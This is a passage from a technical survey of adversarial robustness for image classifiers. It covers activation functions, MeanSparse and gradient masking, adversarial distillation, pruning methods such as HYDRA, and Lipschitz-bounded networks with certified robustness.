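| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 33.12% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% |
| SiLU with a learned shape | 56.38% | 33.76% |

SiLU raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points, more than the best rearrangement of the network's blocks did, and also raised clean accuracy. Learning the activation function's shape made the network slightly less robust, although earlier work had found that learned shapes helped on CIFAR-10.

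The fast training method may exaggerate the benefit of a smooth activation function, because a one-step attack depends entirely on the gradient at a single point and so smoothness helps it most. Under AutoAttack, the published ResNet-50 with GELU is only half a point ahead of the one with ReLU, but the two networks come from different papers.

RobArch-S provides better evidence. Adding SiLU to the nearly finished design raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 36.61% to 39.48%, and then removing a normalization layer added another 0.4 points. With standard adversarial training, the two changes together added 2.7 points under AutoAttack. If SiLU accounted for a similar share of that gain, most of its benefit remains under better training and a stronger attack.

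Using SiLU inside the squeeze-and-excitation modules helped when the rest of the block used ReLU, but reduced robust accuracy by 1.2 points when the rest already used SiLU. These comparisons all involve networks of about 26 million parameters, so they don't show whether larger networks gain as much.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed MeanSparse, which modifies an adversarially trained network without training it again. It works in three steps:

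1. Run images through the network and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel's values after the activation function.
2. Choose a multiplier $\alpha$, which gives each channel a threshold of $\alpha\sigma$.
3. Whenever a value $a$ in that channel is within the threshold of the mean, replace it with the mean:

$$a\;\rightarrow\;\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

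The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for classifying ordinary images, but an attacker can combine many of them into a large change in the output.

For a channel with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.05, so MeanSparse replaces every value from 0.45 to 0.55 with 0.50. If an attack moves a value from 0.52 to 0.54, the next layer receives 0.50 in both cases. But MeanSparse magnifies small changes that cross the threshold. If the attack moves a value from 0.54 to 0.56, the next layer's input jumps from 0.50 to 0.56, three times the original change. A larger $\alpha$ removes more of the attack, but also more of the information that the classifier needs.

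Amini and colleagues applied it to some of the most robust networks on RobustBench:

| Dataset | Original network (AutoAttack) | With MeanSparse (AutoAttack) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 2.6 |

The CIFAR-10 network is Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. By their formula, enlarging a WRN-70-16 to the size of a WRN-94-16 adds only about 0.4 points, so a gain of 1.6 points without training would be about four times as large.

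All three gains are for top-ranked models, and the two CIFAR networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. Amini and colleagues tested the much smaller ResNet-18 only with APGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack. Those results don't show how much MeanSparse helps a small network under the full AutoAttack, or whether it narrows the gap to a large one.

The means and standard deviations that MeanSparse stores aren't parameters in the usual sense, because they aren't trained by gradient descent. They resemble the running averages in batch normalization, which normally aren't included in parameter counts. They also take up very little memory. A ResNet-18 has 17 activation layers with 3,904 channels in total, so MeanSparse stores 7,808 numbers, equal to 0.07% of the network's 11.2 million parameters. The comparison at a fixed parameter budget is therefore fair on this point.

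### Gradient masking in MeanSparse

Within the threshold, MeanSparse's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. If a channel's values are normally distributed and $\alpha$ is 0.25, about a fifth of them fall in this flat region. A gradient-based attack gets no information through those values, even though a large enough change would push them out of the region. The measured gain could come from removing small changes, from hiding useful gradients, or from both.

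Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. They tested it with the gradient-free Square Attack and with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. But they did not report the most direct test, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the network normally but computes gradients as if MeanSparse had left every value unchanged. This would restore the missing gradients.

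A high AutoAttack score doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in another defence that had done well under AutoAttack. Adaptive tests by a method's own designers can also miss weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests.

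Among the published evaluations discussed here, only *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested MeanSparse independently. It measured 58.5% robust accuracy for a MeanSparse ConvNeXt-L on 5,000 ImageNet images. The test used a shortened AutoAttack that wasn't adapted to MeanSparse, so the result is little evidence for or against gradient masking.

### The top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

The top network on RobustBench depends on how the entries are ranked. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, puts the MeanSparse WRN-94-16 first on the main CIFAR-10 track by AutoAttack accuracy alone, with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' original WRN-94-16 first, with 73.71% robust accuracy.

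The most likely explanation is that RobustBench ranks models by the lower figure it lists when another attack does more damage than AutoAttack. If so, some attack has brought the MeanSparse network below 73.71%, and it no longer has an advantage over the original network. An out-of-date list probably isn't the reason, because the same list includes a MeanSparse model in sixth place on ImageNet. A different model is first on ImageNet, although MeanSparse's reported 62.12% should be hard to beat.

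MeanSparse has the highest standard AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but the evidence that this score reflects real robustness is weak. The original WRN-94-16's 73.71% is therefore the safer figure for the current record.

### Replacing the final classifier

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a different change to trained networks. A network's last layer normally scores each class with a weighted sum of the image's features. The new classifier instead measures the distance from the features to a prototype of each class and picks the class with the nearest prototype.

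Each prototype combines a running average of the class's features from training with an average over the images in the current batch that the original classifier assigns to that class. A small learned layer mixes the two averages, adding about 0.8 million parameters to a WRN-28-10 (2.2%) and 2.1 million to a WRN-70-16 or WRN-94-16 (less than 1%).

| Network | Original classifier | New classifier | Change in clean accuracy |
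|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 67.7% | 69.8% | −1.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | 71.3% | 72.9% | −1.4 |
| WRN-94-16 | 74.1% | 76.4% | −1.8 |

These robust accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's evaluation would give, because this evaluation used a quarter of the test images and attacks of 40 steps instead of 100. The 76.4% is therefore not a new record. In the table, the new classifier narrows the gap between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 from 3.6 points to 3.1.

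This method can also mask gradients, since an image's assigned class can change abruptly. An early version that relied only on the batch averages looked robust, but attacks computed on the original classifier defeated it. The final evaluation therefore attacked both the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and added Square Attack, which made it a more suitable test than AutoAttack alone. However, the prediction for one image depends partly on which other images are in the batch, which would be awkward in many applications.

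### Activation amplification and attenuation

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module that trains together with the network. (They abbreviate it A3, but it has nothing to do with adaptive auto attack, the A3 of earlier sections.) In a ResNet-18, the module sits after the last block and rescales that block's 512 channels:

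1. Average each channel over the image and multiply the averages by a learned 512 × 512 matrix. The result determines a mask $m$, which selects some of the channels.
2. Add up the sizes of all the activations to get $s_1$, and those in the selected channels to get $s_2$. Compute $f=\ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$, which is between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the selected channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$. This is the attenuated version, which the network uses to classify images.
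4. During training, also make an amplified version by multiplying the selected channels by $1+f$ and the others by $2-f$.

If $s_1$ is 1,000 and $s_2$ is 100, then $f$ is about 0.67. Attenuation multiplies each selected channel by 0.33 and each other channel by 0.67, while amplification multiplies them by 1.67 and 1.33, respectively.

Training uses the amplified version as a negative example. One extra loss term penalises the network whenever the attenuated version does worse than the amplified version on an attacked image. Another pulls the attenuated version's scores for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified version's scores.

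Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the module off after training, which helps separate its two effects on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, then switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with the module, left on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

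The module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and 2.4 of those 3.0 points remained with the module turned off. Its matrix adds 0.27 million parameters (2.4%), but a designer could delete the module after training and keep most of the AutoAttack gain without the extra parameters.

Leaving the module on added 7.1 points of accuracy under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so it seems mainly to make PGD less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found that longer and larger attacks did more damage and that Square Attack did less than the gradient-based attacks, as expected if there is no masking. Those checks don't explain why the gain was so much larger under PGD-20. Replacing the module's soft, partly random mask with a simple on-or-off rule lowered accuracy by 6.4 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.5 under AutoAttack,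 which also suggests that much of the PGD gain isn't real robustness.

Other add-on modules in the same comparison did worse. FTA2C added 10.7 million parameters, nearly doubling the size of the ResNet-18, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points. CAS and CIFS, which suppress suspicious channels, improved accuracy under PGD-20 but reduced it under AutoAttack.

The 3.0-point gain also starts from a low baseline. Rebuffi and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 50.52% with only random crops and weight averaging, under an attack at least as strong as AutoAttack. It isn't clear that the module would add as much to a network trained that well. The module also didn't help the small network catch up with a larger one, because with plain adversarial training it added 3.4 points to a WRN-34-10, whose lead over the ResNet-18 grew from 3.9 points to 4.3.

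## Small networks taken from large ones by distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a small network (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Pruning trains a large network and then deletes most of its weights. Either way, only the small network has to be deployed. The lower bounds discussed earlier still apply, but starting from a large network may lead to better weights than training a small one directly.

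### Distillation on clean images

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. A teacher's output also shows which wrong classes are plausible. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities, which are usually computed after dividing both networks' scores by a number called the temperature. If the teacher's scores for cat, dog and truck are 6, 3 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3 they become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the difference between dog and truck has more influence on the student.

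This works well for clean accuracy, but robustness is less reliable. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones that has 2.3 million parameters. They used only clean CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy under PGD-20:

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
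| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | 38.21% |
| WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 45.75% | 5.46% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | 21.69% |

The student became fairly robust when its teacher was the adversarially trained ResNet-18, even though the student trained only on clean images, which takes about an eighth as long as adversarial training. The two WideResNets transferred much less of their robustness, although both were more robust than the ResNet-18. A student that agrees with its teacher on clean images may still differ from it on slightly perturbed ones, so later methods also train the student on attacked images.

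### Three distillation losses

Let $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$, and let $x'$ be an attacked version of the image. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and $D$ is the KL divergence. All three methods minimise a weighted sum of a clean term and an attacked term,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{attacked}},$$

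but they define the terms differently and search for $x'$ in different ways.

| Method | Clean term | Attacked term | Quantity the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)$ | $D(S(x'),T(x))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ |
| RSLAD | $D(S(x),T(x))$ | $D(S(x'),T(x))$ | $D(S(x'),T(x))$ |
| AdaAD | $D(S(x),T(x))$ | $D(S(x'),T(x'))$ | $D(S(x'),T(x'))$ |

Goldblum and colleagues, who proposed ARD, usually set $\alpha$ to 1. This removes the clean term, so the method uses the correct label only to generate the attack. They used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, while RSLAD uses no temperature.

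*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation), which replaces the correct label with the teacher's prediction on the clean input throughout training, including in the attack. The teacher has to be robust for this to work. When Zi and colleagues took the soft labels from an ordinarily trained teacher, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.49% to 42.87%. Softening the correct labels by a fixed amount, with no teacher, gave 47.88%.

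*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaAD, which trains the student to match the teacher's output on the same attacked image. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% on a clean image and 55% on the attacked version, RSLAD trains the student to output 80% on the attacked image, while AdaAD trains it to output 55%. AdaAD's attack looks for the altered image on which the two networks' outputs differ most, whether or not either network misclassifies it.

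AdaAD therefore takes more computation to train than ARD or RSLAD, which need the teacher's output only on the clean image. Each of AdaAD's attack steps needs a gradient through the teacher as well as the student, and Goldblum and colleagues count about 70 times as much arithmetic in one pass through a WRN-34-10 as in one through MobileNetV2.

### Results under AutoAttack

The first two rows below come from the RSLAD study and the last two from the AdaAD study, all on CIFAR-10. The teacher outperforms a student trained with TRADES without distillation, and the last column shows how much of that gap the best distilled student closed.

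| Student | Alone (TRADES) | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 49.19% | 51.49% | – | 53.08% (WRN-34-10) | 59% |
| MobileNetV2 | 47.17% | 48.34% | 50.17% | – | 53.08% (WRN-34-10) | 51% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.21% | 48.07% | 48.66% | 51.37% | 57.71% (WRN-34-20) | 25% |
| MobileNetV2 | 45.67% | 44.04% | 46.75% | 47.66% | 57.71% (WRN-34-20) | 17% |

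In the RSLAD study, MobileNetV2 trained with a teacher was about a point more robust than ResNet-18 trained without one, although ResNet-18 has five times as many parameters. ARD did much worse: on ResNet-18, it beat TRADES by half a point under PGD-20 and did not beat it under AutoAttack.

The two studies disagree about RSLAD. In the AdaAD study, it was slightly worse than TRADES on the ResNet-18. That study used a different teacher, a third less training, and $\alpha=1$, which removed RSLAD's clean term, so the method may need more careful tuning than the first study suggests. Training time also had a small effect in the first study. When Zi and colleagues trained TRADES for the same 300 epochs as RSLAD, the share of the gap closed on ResNet-18 fell from 59% to 56%.

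AdaAD did best when the training attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the limit in the test. This raised the ResNet-18 to 54.23% and closed 59% of the gap to the WRN-34-20. The other methods fell below 40% when trained with attacks that large. Such attacks can alter an image enough that the clean prediction is no longer a sensible target, and of the three methods, only AdaAD lets the target change with the image.

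Much of the benefit of distillation doesn't require a large teacher. Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distil a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, which raised accuracy from 49.23% to 50.75%, two thirds of the gain from the WRN-34-10 teacher. A large network could presumably also improve by distillation from a teacher of its own size, which would widen the gap between the two sizes again.

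Extra data has also helped the ResNet-18 more than any of these teachers has. Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images and no teacher, 4.3 points more than AdaAD's best student. The distilled students trained on only the original 50,000 images.

### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

Zi and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 student did best with a mid-sized teacher. It reached 51.49% accuracy with a WRN-34-10 teacher, but only 50.27% with a WRN-70-16 that itself reached 57.20%. They suggested that a very large teacher becomes too complex for the student to imitate.

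Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tried stronger teachers from RobustBench and found a much larger effect. They used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 with each one:

| Teacher | Teacher (AutoAttack) | Student (AutoAttack) | Student's late fall under PGD-20 | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, Chen and Lee | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98% |
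| WRN-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 68% |
| WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 20% |
| WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 15% |

A ResNet-18 trained alone with TRADES reached 46.46% in the same study, so using the most robust teacher gave a worse result than using no teacher. Teacher size can't be the main reason, because the WRN-70-16 was a good teacher and the much smaller WRN-28-10 was the worst of the four.

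The last column counts the training images on which the student's attacks transfer to the teacher. Lee and Chung compute the teacher's predictions for three versions of each image: the clean image, a version that fools the student, and a version designed to fool the teacher. The image is transferable if the second prediction is at least as close to the third as to the first. If attacks on the student rarely affect the teacher, the teacher still assigns almost all probability to the correct class. Its soft labels are then nearly the same as ordinary labels, and the student overfits much as it would in plain adversarial training.

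An experiment provides stronger evidence that confidence causes the problem than the correlation between four teachers does. Lee and Chung took the WRN-70-16, a good teacher, and gradually mixed the correct labels into its output. As the targets became more certain, the student's predictions under attack varied more from one training set to another, and robust overfitting tended to increase with this variation.

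Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), gives each training image a weight equal to the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's attacked image:

$$w_i=-\sum_k T_k(x_i')\log T_k(x_i').$$

Suppose there are ten classes. If the teacher gives the correct class 99% and divides the rest equally, the weight is 0.08. If it gives two classes 50% and 40% and divides the rest equally, the weight is 1.15, about fifteen times as large. Calculating the weights takes no extra attacks on the teacher, so it adds almost no computation to training.

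With Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 as the teacher, SAAD raised the ResNet-18 to 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for the same distillation loss without the weights. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 49.88% and 43.57%. The improvement also held under attacks that use no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The ResNet-18 closed only 14% of the 27-point gap between TRADES and its teacher.

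Choosing a better teacher helped more than the weights did. With a WRN-34-20 teacher whose robust accuracy is about 58%, the student reached 52.55% without the weights and 52.69% with them. SAAD is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance whether a teacher is suitable.

Early stopping would probably reduce SAAD's advantage too. The comparison seems to use networks from the end of training, since plain adversarial training scored 40.85%, close to the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues got at the end of a 300-epoch run. Their best checkpoint from that run scored 44.73%. The declines Lee and Chung report imply that SAAD's lead over RSLAD under PGD-20 would have been about 1.7 points instead of 6.2 if they had kept each student's best checkpoint.

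On TinyImageNet, distillation closed a larger share of the gap, 56%. A PreActResNet-18 reached 13.33% with TRADES and 23.42% with SAAD, while its WRN-28-10 teacher reached 31.30%. The teacher had trained on images from a diffusion model that learned from all of ImageNet, so the student may have benefited from this outside data as well as from the teacher's greater size.

### Images a small network doesn't learn

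Lee and Chung's follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), traces the trouble to particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and stopped each at its peak robust accuracy. They then counted the training images that all 60 networks misclassified under attack:

| Network | Parameters | Images misclassified by all 60 |
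|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 million | 1,559 |

They call these images "robustly unlearnable" for that architecture. A large teacher may classify many of them correctly and confidently, using features that the small student never learns.

A simplified model with two classes shows why this would hurt the student. Some images contain a feature that the student can detect, and others contain only a feature that it can't. If $f$ is the student's score for an image and $q$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the score is

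$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}-q.$$

When the student can't detect an image's feature, its score for that image starts near zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A teacher with $q=0.99$ then produces a gradient of −0.49, which pushes the score up. The student can raise the score only by memorising random noise in that image, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity on other images. A teacher with $q=0.5$ produces no gradient, so training doesn't push the student to memorise the noise. Lee and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, robust test error on images with the detectable feature tends to zero with the uncertain teacher but stays near 50% or higher with the confident one.

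Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. A ResNet-18's robust test accuracy fell when it trained with a confident teacher or no teacher, but stayed stable with an uncertain one. Across a larger collection of teachers, a student's robustness correlated negatively with its teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and positively with the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images. A designer can estimate this entropy by training one ordinary robust network, noting the images it gets wrong under attack, and measuring how uncertain each candidate teacher is on them.

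The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung tried five methods, including ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD, with a confident teacher (entropy 0.06) and an uncertain one (entropy 1.88, where the maximum is 2.30). Under AutoAttack, the students averaged 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. Overfitting explains only part of this gap. Under PGD-20, the gap was 12.5 points at the end of training and, calculated from the reported declines, 5.8 points when each student was at its peak.

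The methods described so far produce one student per training run. *ProARD* (2025) instead trains a wide range of robust students together, which would suit a designer who needs different sizes for different devices.

### Pruning compared with training from scratch

Pruning removes parts of a large network, the opposite of GRAPE, which grows a small network during training. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) combines pruning with adversarial training. The method alternates between updating the weights on attacked images, while pulling them towards a pruned copy of the network, and updating that copy by keeping only the filters with the largest weights. By the end, the network is close to its pruned copy, so deleting the other filters does little damage.

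The table compares the accuracy on MNIST under PGD of pruned networks and networks of the same shape adversarially trained from scratch. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes, and the last column shows the best result from pruning any of the larger starting networks.

| Parameters | From scratch | Pruned from a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| about 13,500 | 11.35% | 92.16% |
| about 53,000 | 11.35% | 93.93% |
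| about 207,000 | 91.38% | 94.77% |
| about 822,000 | 93.51% | 95.44% |

11.35% is the share of 1s in the test set, so the two smallest networks were classifying every image as a 1. Ye, Xu and colleagues tried to train the smallest with seven weight initialisations, several optimisers and ten random seeds. Training almost always got stuck at the same point. It got further only with the Adam optimiser and two of the seven initialisations, and even then the resulting network was much worse than the pruned one. Copying a larger network's initial weights didn't reliably help either.

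On CIFAR-10, pruning brought smaller gains. A ResNet-18 with a sixteenth of the usual width had 34.40% accuracy under PGD attack when trained from scratch and 38.01% when pruned from a larger network. The full-width version reached 49.31%, so pruning closed about a quarter of the gap. At an eighth of the usual width, pruning added only 0.7 percentage points.

### HYDRA

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argued that a small weight may still be important for robustness, so the robust loss should decide which weights to remove. HYDRA works like this:

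1. Give a large network adversarial training.
2. Freeze its weights and give each one an importance score, initially proportional to the weight.
3. Run the network on attacked images using only the weights whose scores are largest in size. For 99% pruning, this means the top 1% in each layer. Compute the gradient of the robust loss with respect to all the scores, including those of the unused weights, and update them. A weight can therefore return if its score rises.
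4. After 20 epochs, delete the low-scoring weights permanently and give the remaining ones further adversarial training.

The starting scores matter a great deal. At 90% and 95% pruning, networks pruned from random starting scores were usually no better than networks trained from scratch.

An unpruned VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15 million parameters, reached 51.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack. Its training included 500,000 extra photographs.

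| Weights removed | Sparse network from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

With either 90% or 99% of the weights pruned, HYDRA recovered a little over 60% of the robustness lost by training the sparse network from scratch. At 99%, about 153,000 weights remained. AutoAttack results were available only for the unpruned network, which had 48.3% robust accuracy, and the 95% pruned network, which had 44.8%. This 3.5-point drop is about the same as the drop under the weaker attack.

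Larger networks tolerate pruning better. Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a WRN-28-10 and lost only 0.3 points. That leaves about 3.7 million weights, fewer than the 6.1 million in an unpruned WRN-28-4. The loss was larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% pruning and to 13.0% at 99%.

These figures depend on removing individual weights, which leaves irregular gaps. The device has to store the position of each remaining weight, and the network may not run faster. Removing whole filters avoids both problems, but removing half of VGG-16's filters with HYDRA lowered robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0%, a far larger loss than removing 90% of the individual weights.

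The best pruning method is hard to identify. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) identified 26 methods and found that the original evaluations used different training set-ups and attacks, so the published numbers aren't directly comparable. HYDRA's results are therefore most informative when compared with the baselines from the same study. To compare methods more consistently, Piras, Pintor and colleagues built a common benchmark with stronger attacks.

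### Limited capacity or failed training

A small network may lack robustness because no setting of its weights is robust, or because training doesn't find the settings that are. The pruning results on MNIST show that the smallest networks fail for the second reason. A pruned network with about 13,500 parameters can reach 92% accuracy under PGD, so robust weights exist at that size, but training from scratch didn't find them.

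This also weakens the evidence for the law of robustness, though it doesn't refute the law. Bubeck and Sellke pointed to the jump in robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments. In the pruning study, networks trained from scratch show a similar jump between 53,000 and 207,000 parameters, but pruned networks do not. The jump seems to mark the size at which adversarial training starts to work, and is weak evidence of the size that robustness requires.

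On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 has also performed well below its capacity in most of these experiments. Gowal and colleagues trained one to 58.50% robust accuracy, so the training method and the data must explain why it reached only 49% to 54% with TRADES or a teacher.

In HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy and removed half of its weights without changing the others. The remaining network reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD. The original network therefore already contained a robust one, although choosing which of 15 million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training.

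The best evidence for a real capacity limit is that the number of "unlearnable" images falls steeply as networks grow. But Lee and Chung's theory assumes that the student can't detect certain features, so it can't show that real students have this limitation. Their figures also suggest that a ResNet-18 has enough parameters to classify most of these images correctly under attack. With the confident teacher, the students ended training with about 96% accuracy on attacked training images, which leaves roughly 2,200 errors, fewer than half of the 5,217 images in the unlearnable set. The ResNet-18 does this by memorising the images, and nobody has shown whether a network of that size could instead learn features that also work on new images.

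## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The robust accuracies reported so far all come from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. Robustness can instead be proved for networks designed with a fixed upper limit on their Lipschitz constant, the quantity that appears in the law of robustness. With that limit, one forward pass is enough to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the network's prediction for a given image.

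### Attacks and certificates

A certificate for an image is a distance within which no attack can change the network's prediction. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least that radius. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

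A network can be robust even if no one can prove it, and proving how robust a network is may show that it is not very robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a linear classifier, where a simple formula gives an input's exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant only approximately doesn't prove robustness either. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to training images and penalise the network whenever its output changes too much. On MNIST, their best network kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.20 per pixel, while the accuracy of the unconstrained networks collapsed. But random noise rarely points in the worst direction, so Khan and colleagues describe this robustness as empirical rather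 than certified.

### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a network computes a list of scores $F(x)$, one per class, and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ for Euclidean distance. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, the list of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Let $a$ be the resulting change in the winning score and $b$ the change in a rival's score. The gap between the two can shrink by at most

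$$|a-b|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|.$$

The worst case is when the winning score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For example, a network with $L=1$ scores an image 1.3 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. A change of length 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 0.424, which leaves cat ahead by at least 0.076. Scaling up all the scores wouldn't change the radius, because the margin and $L$ would grow by the same factor.

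A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image. An attack reduced that margin to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was certified robust within a distance of 0.24.

### Layers with a constant of 1

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For an ordinary network this product is usually too large to be useful, since twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million. The usual solution is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

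The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, keep it at or below 1 by rescaling. Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer uses

$$W=\theta D^{-1/2},\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j\big|\theta^\top\theta\big|_{ij},$$

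where $D$ is a diagonal matrix. If the columns of $\theta$ are (1, 0) and (1, 1), its largest singular value is 1.62. The diagonal entries of $D$ are 2 and 3, so the method divides the columns by $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$, which brings the largest singular value down to exactly 1.

Other methods make the matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length. One uses the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. In two dimensions, this is a rotation by a learned angle. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that each update is almost exactly a rotation. It corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per epoch.

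Orthogonal layers help because they don't shrink their input, which would also shrink the margin. If each of 30 layers reduced the difference between two classes by 5%, only about a fifth of the difference would remain, but the certificate would still have to use a Lipschitz constant of 1. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these layers to object detection, gives the related reason that small singular values weaken the gradients during training.

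The activation function should also preserve the length of its input vector. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can shorten the vector, as when it turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3). The usual replacement, MaxMin, sorts the two values into (3, −1), which keeps the length the same. It has no learned parameters.

These restrictions rule out some useful components. The standard attention layer in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no ordinary convolutions.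 Each block instead shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, which takes no parameters.

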